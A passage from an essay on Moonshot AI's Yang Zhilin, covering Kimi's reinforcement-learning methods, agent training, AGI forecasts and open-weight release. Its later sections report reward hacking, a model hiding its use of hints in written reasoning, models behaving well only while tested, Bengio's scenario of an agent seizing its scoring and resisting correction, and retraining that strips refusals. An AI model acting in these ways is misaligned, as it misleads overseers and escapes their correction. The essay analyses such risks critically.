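4. A penalty keeps the new model close to the old one, so that one lucky batch cannot change it too much.

The parameters move in this direction:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[(r_j-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)-\frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

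Here π is the model's probability of producing attempt *y* at problem *x*, *r̄* is the average reward, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. This is why Moonshot later chose problems of moderate difficulty for K2.

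The method rewards only the final answer. Moonshot left out the usual value function, which estimates partway through how well an attempt is going, because it might penalize a mistake that the model later corrects. Moonshot also didn't use a separate search over possible lines of reasoning. With up to 128,000 tokens of context, the model can try an idea, find the mistake and go back within one text. The long context Yang had bet on earlier now also gave the model room to reason.

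Long reasoning also costs money, and k1.5 tended to overthink, as k0-math had, so Moonshot added a length reward. Among correct attempts at the same problem, the shortest gained half a point and the longest lost half a point. A wrong attempt could lose points for being long but couldn't gain any for being short.

In January 2025 k1.5 scored 77.5 on AIME 2024 and 96.2 on MATH-500, while OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4 and 94.8. It trailed o1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 62.5 to o1's 67.2. These were excellent results for the time, but on the same day DeepSeek released R1, which used a similar method, had open weights and got most of the attention.

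The report also shows that training k1.5 took more than Yang's "100 pieces of data" and the model's own thinking. Moonshot trained its answer checker on about 800,000 examples, though people may not have labelled all of them by hand. The checker had to recognise equivalent answers written differently, such as *a*² − 4 and (*a* + 2)(*a* − 2). In spot checks, a checker that reasoned before judging was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% for one that gave a score directly.

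### From a brain in a vat to an agent

In his second long interview with Zhang, in the summer of 2025, Yang described a reasoning model as a "brain in a vat", after the thought experiment about a brain with no contact with the world. Such a model can think for a long time without learning anything new. An agent acts, reads the result and decides what to do next. For instance, it runs a program, sees the error message and changes the code.

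Yang placed the two on a ladder of five levels that OpenAI had drawn up in 2024: chat, reasoning, agents, innovation and organisation. He did not think a developer had to climb them in order. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* reports his example, Anthropic's Claude, which he considered a very good agent without especially strong reasoning. K2's launch results give him some support. All the models below answered without an extended period of reasoning first:

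| Test, July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.8 | 72.5 | 54.6 |
| Customer service with tools (Tau2-bench) | 66.1 | 67.6 | 54.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 49.5 | 33.9 | 37.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 75.1 | 74.9 | 66.3 |

K2 was well ahead of Claude in mathematics but behind it in repairing software. Although a model can be strong in one of these abilities and weaker in the other, improving one can still improve the other, and Moonshot soon combined them.

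Training data for agents hardly exists on the internet, because people seldom write down every step of a job along with what their tools returned, so Moonshot generated its own. According to *Kimi K2*, the team collected more than 3,000 real tools and had models invent over 20,000 others, in fields from financial trading to robot control. It then generated thousands of agents with different sets of tools, and gave each agent tasks with written criteria for success. One model played the user, another simulated the tools, including their failures, and a third judged the outcome. Moonshot fine-tuned only on the successful runs. Yang's forecast of heavy inference makes more sense given this process, because each example requires output from several models and many examples are discarded.

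A simulated tool may behave differently from a real one, so Moonshot ran actual code for programming tasks and could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once. It also designed K2 with agents in mind. Doubling the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that attend to other tokens in parallel, would have lowered the error by only 0.5 to 1.2%. With 128,000 tokens of context, it would have raised the computation needed to run the model by 83%, a large increase for an agent that has to carry a long history of actions.

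K2 Thinking followed in November 2025. It reasons between actions and, according to Moonshot, can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it scored 23.9% without tools and 44.9% with them. This is good evidence for Yang's distinction because the same model did almost twice as well when it could look things up and run calculations. It also scored 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 60.2% on BrowseComp, the web research test. Those were leading results then, but Kimi K3 scored 31 points higher on BrowseComp eight months later.

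### AI that trains AI

Yang's main worry about agents in 2025 was that they did not generalise. An agent trained on certain tools and tasks may do well on similar tests and badly in an unfamiliar office. People cannot build a training environment for every job, so he thought the solution might be to have AI do more of the training. Using AI to train AI belongs to the fourth level, innovation, so the third level, agents, may not be complete until the fourth has begun.

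K2's invented tools and simulated users were already a step in this direction, though people designed the process. In a March 2026 talk, Yang extended the idea into three stages of training. Developers first relied on data people had produced, then on large-scale RL with tasks people had selected. In the third stage, AI leads the research, writing new tasks and environments, defining the rewards and exploring new architectures.

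Of these, the rewards are probably the hardest to hand over. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Yang has said that rewards are easily hacked, though he was talking about people. In the 2025 interview he compared running a company to training a model, an analogy The AI Corner also mentions. Giving staff detailed instructions is like fine-tuning on examples, while setting goals and rewarding results is like RL. The second approach leaves more room for initiative, but employees may meet the target without doing what the company wanted.

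Moonshot's reports describe steps to avoid rewarding models for lucky guesses and false claims. For k1.5, the team removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which a model can get right by luck. It also dropped any problem that a model could guess the answer to within eight tries without reasoning. K2's training included a separate check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

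For tasks with no right answer, such as creative writing, K2 compared pairs of its own responses against written standards, and Moonshot used its preferences as the reward. To keep its judgements accurate, Moonshot kept training it on results from tasks that a program could check. This is a sensible precaution, but it assumes that better judgement in mathematics and code carries over to essays. And if AI writes the task, the reward and the standards for judging, a mistake common to all three will not show up in the score.

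### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Yang's hopes for RL depend on whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it learned in pre-training. Moonshot has made statements that lean toward each view. The K2 report discusses agents going beyond human data and acquiring superhuman abilities through exploration. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2*, calls pre-training the "crucial foundation" that gives RL its starting knowledge.

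Researchers test this by giving a model many tries. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, a single try will probably fail, but at least one of 256 tries will succeed 99.4% of the time. RL might raise the chance per try to 80%, which would make the model far more useful without enabling it to solve any problem it could not solve before.

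Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries grew. RL had concentrated the trained models on approaches that usually worked and caused them to stop using some that worked only occasionally.

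With many tries, a model can get some answers right by luck. Answers in AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit a given answer in 256 tries about 23% of the time. But Yue and colleagues read some of the successful reasoning and found it valid, and in programming a lucky guess rarely passes the tests.

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, answered that most such experiments stop too early. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original never solved, however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where the original already did well, the range of solvable problems stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues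 would have predicted.

Two later studies explain part of the disagreement. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model a set of made-up text operations, then used RL to train it to combine them. The model learned to handle longer combinations than any in its training, but it did not when RL covered only single operations. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue built artificial tasks so that they knew exactly what a model had been trained on. RL extended the model's abilities when the problems were slightly harder than those it could already solve and pre-training had supplied the basic skills.

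So RL can probably build new skills out of old ones, but it needs the old ones to start from. All these experiments used models far smaller than K2, and they don't show the limit of what the leading developers can achieve with much longer training.

For agents, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a job takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will finish the job about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will finish more than a third of the time. But RL can only improve a step that the model sometimes gets right. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero, and someone has to provide an easier version of the task first. People still did much of that work for K2, and in Yang's third stage AI would take it over.

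## What Yang says about AGI, its risks and open release

Yang hopes AI will take over much of the work of training AI. His forecasts of AGI have become vaguer since 2024, but his optimism has hardly changed.

### From three years to no fixed date

In February 2024 Yang called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. When Zhang Xiaojun asked what he could imagine in three years, he said there would be "some degree of AGI", meaning that AI could do many of the things people do today and might do them better. He also expected AI that improves without human data, and one general model for text, images, video and everything else, both within two to three years.

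The three years end in February 2027. AI can already do much of what people did at work in 2024, especially programming, so by Yang's loose definition the forecast has come true. But he set no threshold for "some degree", and he could have been proved wrong only if progress had nearly stopped.

Yang told Overseas Unicorn that month that true AGI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, because scaling still had two or three orders of magnitude to go. His interviewers put the training cost of the coming models, such as GPT-4.5, at around $300 million. A hundred to a thousand times that is $30 billion to $300 billion, so Yang's figure is at the top of that range. He thought an AGI company would have to earn much of the money along the way rather than raise it all from investors, and that training would also become cheaper.

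By November 2024 he sounded more cautious. When reporters asked how far away AGI was, he said the field was still in its early stages. He said models did not reason well enough and had little ability to interact with their users or the outside world.

In his 2025 interview, Yang no longer treated AGI as an event. "AGI may be a direction", he said, according to The AI Corner, and no final step would make it arrive overnight. He pointed out that models already beat 99% of people in mathematics and programming contests. He also compared AI to the steam engine, which engineers developed quickly but took a century to reorganise the economy.

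This change is reasonable because abilities arrive unevenly. K2, for example, beat Claude at mathematics but lost to it at repairing software. But AGI as a direction has no arrival date to miss, so the newer view is much harder to test than the old one. Yang has not kept to it strictly. In his January 2026 talk at AGI-Next, which Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) reproduces almost in full, he again spoke of AGI as something researchers would achieve. He thought they would achieve it sooner with models that start from a great deal of pre-trained knowledge than with models that start from almost none.

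Yang linked his view of AGI to *The Beginning of Infinity*, a 2011 book by the physicist David Deutsch, which Yang was reading at the time. He singled out two statements from it, that problems are inevitable and that problems are soluble. Deutsch argues that nobody can foresee every problem, because nobody can predict what people will discover. He also argues that every problem has a solution unless the laws of physics rule one out, that people find solutions by creating knowledge, and that each solution reveals new problems.

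In Deutsch's account, most societies before the scientific revolution stagnated because they had no good way to improve their explanations. Yang's example was thunder, which people explained as anger. He applied the same idea to Moonshot, saying that overcoming the current limits of reinforcement learning would only reveal the next ones. In 2024 he had compared his work to driving towards a range of snow-capped mountains, and he now said he hoped the mountain had no end.

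Deutsch is an unusual source for a believer in scaling to draw on, because he argues in the same book that AI research had made no real progress towards general intelligence and would first need a new understanding of creativity.

### Work and meaning

Yang told Overseas Unicorn that a piece of software in 2024 contained the intelligence of about 1,000 programmers and stayed the way they made it. He said future software might contain the intelligence of a million people and improve every day. He expected that fewer people would work for money and that people would spend more of their time in what he called the spiritual world, perhaps in a huge virtual space. He also said that training on many languages together would affect culture and values, but didn't say how.

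In 2025 he divided the meaning of human life into creation, experience and love. He expected AI to eventually take over most creative work, but not experience or love. He also described AI as a magnifier of civilisation. A person needs twenty or thirty years to learn a subject from the beginning, and he thought AI would shorten this and so speed up science. He expected the economic transition to take years and said society would have to rebuild how people earn a share of what the economy produces.

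Experience and love may give life meaning, but most people also need the income they get from work. If AI does that work, their income will depend on who owns the AI and what governments redistribute. The steam engine is an only partly reassuring precedent, because people had a century to adjust to it and Yang expects this transition to take years.

His plans for Moonshot's products are also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will not change love. In 2024 he said the long-term value of an AI product depended on how much personal information people were willing to give it. To earn users' trust, he wanted an AI so engaging and human-like that they would treat it as a friend and tell it anything. He conceded that society might not accept assigning everyone a lifelong partner.

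### Short answers on risk in 2024

In the Tencent News interview, Zhang asked Yang about Geoffrey Hinton's repeated calls for AI safety. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Yang replied that this concern showed how much confidence Hinton had in the growth of the technology, and called him the opposite of LeCun. Yang was right about Hinton's confidence, but he treated a warning about danger as a forecast of what AI would be able to do, and did not say whether he thought the danger was real.

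Zhang then asked what Yang would do to protect humanity if he came to head the world's most successful AI company. Yang said some of the preconditions for thinking about this were not yet in place, but that Moonshot was willing to work with others in society and to put more safety measures into its models. When Zhang asked what he would least like to see if AGI kept developing, he named nothing. He said he was rather optimistic and believed AGI could take human civilisation to its next stage.

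Moonshot then had 80 employees and had not yet matched GPT-4, so a detailed plan for controlling AGI would have been guesswork. That excuse has weakened with every model since, and it hardly applies now that the company has released Kimi K3.

In November 2024 a reporter asked Yang about competition from Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. He said AGI would be a great outcome no matter who achieved it. This is a generous comment on business rivalry, but anyone who worries about accidents or the concentration of power will think it matters a lot who builds AGI and how carefully.

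When Overseas Unicorn asked about Anthropic's emphasis on explainability, the effort to find out why a model produces what it does, Yang answered that it is at its core a matter of trust. He expected scaling to ensure that models never, or almost never, make false statements, and said nobody would then need an explanation, because everything they say would be correct. He also suggested that explanation might be just one part of alignment, and that a model's written chain of reasoning already counts as a kind of explanation.

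This is sensible for facts, since few people ask how a reliable calculator gets its answers. But researchers who study the inside of models also want to know how a model will act. A model could be right about every fact and still pursue a goal its developer never intended.

Written reasoning does not fully resolve this either. In 2025, Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models disclosed using them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

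### Kimi's answer

Asked in the 2025 interview whether AI would destroy human civilisation, Yang said he did not think so. He added that nobody could say there was no risk, but that people could do a lot about it. The AI Corner quotes no specific measures.

His best-known remark on the subject is a reply from Kimi, taken from a conversation he recounted at the end of his AGI-Next talk on 10 January 2026. The conversation started with the idea that AGI might let people and AI explore the universe together but might also threaten humanity. Kimi's reply was that such an AI is more than an ordinary tool because it can raise the limits of human civilisation, and it mentioned cancers that doctors cannot cure, energy problems and badly designed social systems. The reply supported continuing despite the risks, on the grounds that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation.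 It added that people might manage the risks well along the way and that fear should not halt progress.

ChinaTalk attributes this argument to Kimi. The English text in Wallstreetcn has no quotation marks, so it is hard to tell where the model's answer ends and Yang's words resume. Yang plainly agreed with the argument, though. He called the answer very enlightening, then said he hoped to continue to K4, K5 and eventually K100 over the next ten to twenty years.

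Kimi's agreement adds no independent support. A few minutes earlier, Yang had said that making a model is essentially making a worldview, and that its developers decide what a good AI should be like and which values it should pursue. If so, Kimi's answer reflects Moonshot's choices and its training data.

He presented this as a question of taste, in Steve Jobs's sense of the word. He did not expect models to converge, because a chief executive's intelligence differs from a musician's, whereas electricity is the same in Shenzhen and Beijing. In 2024 he had predicted that within fifty years AGI would be as interchangeable as electricity. The newer view gives developers more responsibility for a model's values, but taste is a weak safeguard if those values turn out to be wrong.

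The argument itself also has a gap. It compares continuing with giving up for good, and leaves out going more slowly. Suppose AGI would bring equal benefits every year for *T* years, and a pause of *d* years would lower the chance of a permanent disaster by *q*. The pause costs *d* years of benefits and saves about *qT* years on average, so it is worthwhile if

$$q > \frac{d}{T}$$

If the pause lasts ten years and the benefits last a thousand, the pause only has to cut the risk by about one percentage point to be worthwhile. But a person dying of cancer cannot wait ten years, and a pause may not reduce the risk at all if other countries carry on. The calculation depends most heavily on the assumption that the disaster is permanent. If people can recover from it, the case for waiting is much weaker.

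### Can people fix the problems afterwards?

Yang has never set out his case for optimism in one place, but his remarks form a coherent argument. On this view, nobody can write detailed safeguards for a technology that does not exist yet. Since AGI arrives one ability at a time, its problems will also appear one at a time, mostly in systems still too weak to do great harm. People will learn from each problem, and AI will help them learn faster. Most technologies have become safer in roughly this way, through accidents and repairs. Delaying AGI would also leave diseases uncured for longer.

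Hinton would reply that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can become more intelligent than the people repairing it. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it all, which people cannot do. To be useful, an agent has to set itself smaller goals on the way to a large one, and gaining more control helps with almost any goal. Hinton also points out that there are very few cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

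Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field and a former co-author of Yang's, warned about reward hacking in a 2023 essay. He argued that a sufficiently capable agent trained on rewards might find that taking control of the scoring is the surest way to get a high score. It would then have a reason to stop people from taking control back. This concern bears directly on Yang's plan to let AI define the rewards for training other AI.

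Both sides expect serious problems, but they disagree about whether people will still be able to correct a very capable AI after its faults appear. Deutsch's second statement does not settle this, because people may not solve a soluble problem in time.

Moonshot's development of QK-Clip shows what correcting a problem normally requires. In the AGI-Next talk, Yang said that attention scores grew explosively in a medium-sized test of Muon, and that the engineers tried several remedies before choosing QK-Clip. K2 then trained without trouble, and Yang called the smooth curve of its falling error the most beautiful thing he had seen in 2025.

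The repair worked because the fault showed up on a chart during a test smaller than the real run, and the model neither hid the fault nor resisted the change. Hinton and Bengio worry about systems that do not meet these conditions. Gradual progress helps only if weaker systems show the same faults as stronger ones, and a model that can recognise a test may behave well until the test is over. Developers have so far corrected most of the faults they have found, which supports Yang's view for today's models but is much weaker evidence about a system that understands its own training better than its developers do.

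### From closed to open models

Yang has publicly reversed his position on open weights. In February 2024 he told Zhang that open models were behind closed ones and that the gap did not look temporary. He argued that traditional open-source software improves because anyone can contribute to it, but a language model still comes from one central developer, and many outside contributions have never been tested with enough computing power to show that they work. He therefore expected talent and money to gather around closed models.

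He concluded that it would most likely be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to open-source it. He thought companies that were behind might do so, or that companies might open-source small models to disrupt the market, since those were worthless anyway. He also told Overseas Unicorn that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, was in an awkward position. Because its users were scattered, he said, it could not improve from their feedback as its closed rival Midjourney did.

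DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 undermined much of this. Liu (2026), who spent 100 hours inside Moonshot for a profile in the Chinese magazine *Renwu*, describes an annual meeting that March at which nearly every question was about DeepSeek. Recruiters wanted to know what to tell candidates who also had an offer from DeepSeek. But many researchers were excited, because a little-known Chinese company had won respect worldwide with a strong open model. One of them said, "In a way, DeepSeek saved us." Moonshot narrowed its strategy to model quality, and that July it released K2 with open weights. As Liu notes, outsiders do not know what the founders said to one another, so DeepSeek's influence on Yang himself is likely but unconfirmed.

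By January 2026 Yang was praising open source for helping Chinese models become standards, and he hoped China would set more of them. He devoted his Zhongguancun Forum speech in March to open source. Li reports that the speech's title was about open-source AI speeding up the exploration of the limits of intelligence. Yang now presented open release as a way to give everyone cheap access to intelligence.

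Yang's stated position on open release has reversed, but Moonshot's conduct has changed less. In 2024 he had said that companies that were behind might release their models, and in July 2025 Moonshot trailed the best American companies and had lost much of its public attention to DeepSeek. K3 was still slightly behind two American models when it came out. His old rule was about a company with the best model in the world, and Moonshot has not yet had to decide whether to release such a model openly.

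His earlier claim that open models would stay behind has also held up, though narrowly. Tang Jie, Yang's former teacher, warned at AGI-Next that Chinese success with open models could be misleading, because most of the leading American models are closed and the real gap might be growing.

The main safety objection, which none of these reasons addresses, is that nobody can recall released weights. A company that discovers criminals using a model on its own servers can block them, change the model or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the company has no control over the copies. Other people can also retrain the model, as Cursor did with K2.5 for ordinary commercial purposes, and the same technique can remove a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. Hinton has compared releasing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop.

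Some Chinese scientists share the concern. In October 2023 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both at Tsinghua, joined Bengio and others in calling for compulsory registration of models above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies and derived versions. They also wanted governments to set red lines and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Nobody could do this for a model with open weights, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

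Supporters of open release have good answers to part of this. Outside researchers can examine an open model and test its safety without the developer's permission, and no single company or government can cut off everyone else's access. Defenders, as well as attackers, can use the model. K3's size also limits who can run it. At four bits per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, so just holding the model in memory requires at least eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. That rules out most individuals working at home, but not a company, government or criminal group that can rent the machines.

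The danger K3 adds depends on what people could already do with other models. Since K3 was nearly as capable as the best closed models at its release, it probably added danger mainly by letting people use such abilities without a provider watching. If someone finds a serious misuse of K3, Moonshot can try to prevent it in K4, but anyone who has already downloaded K3 can keep using it.
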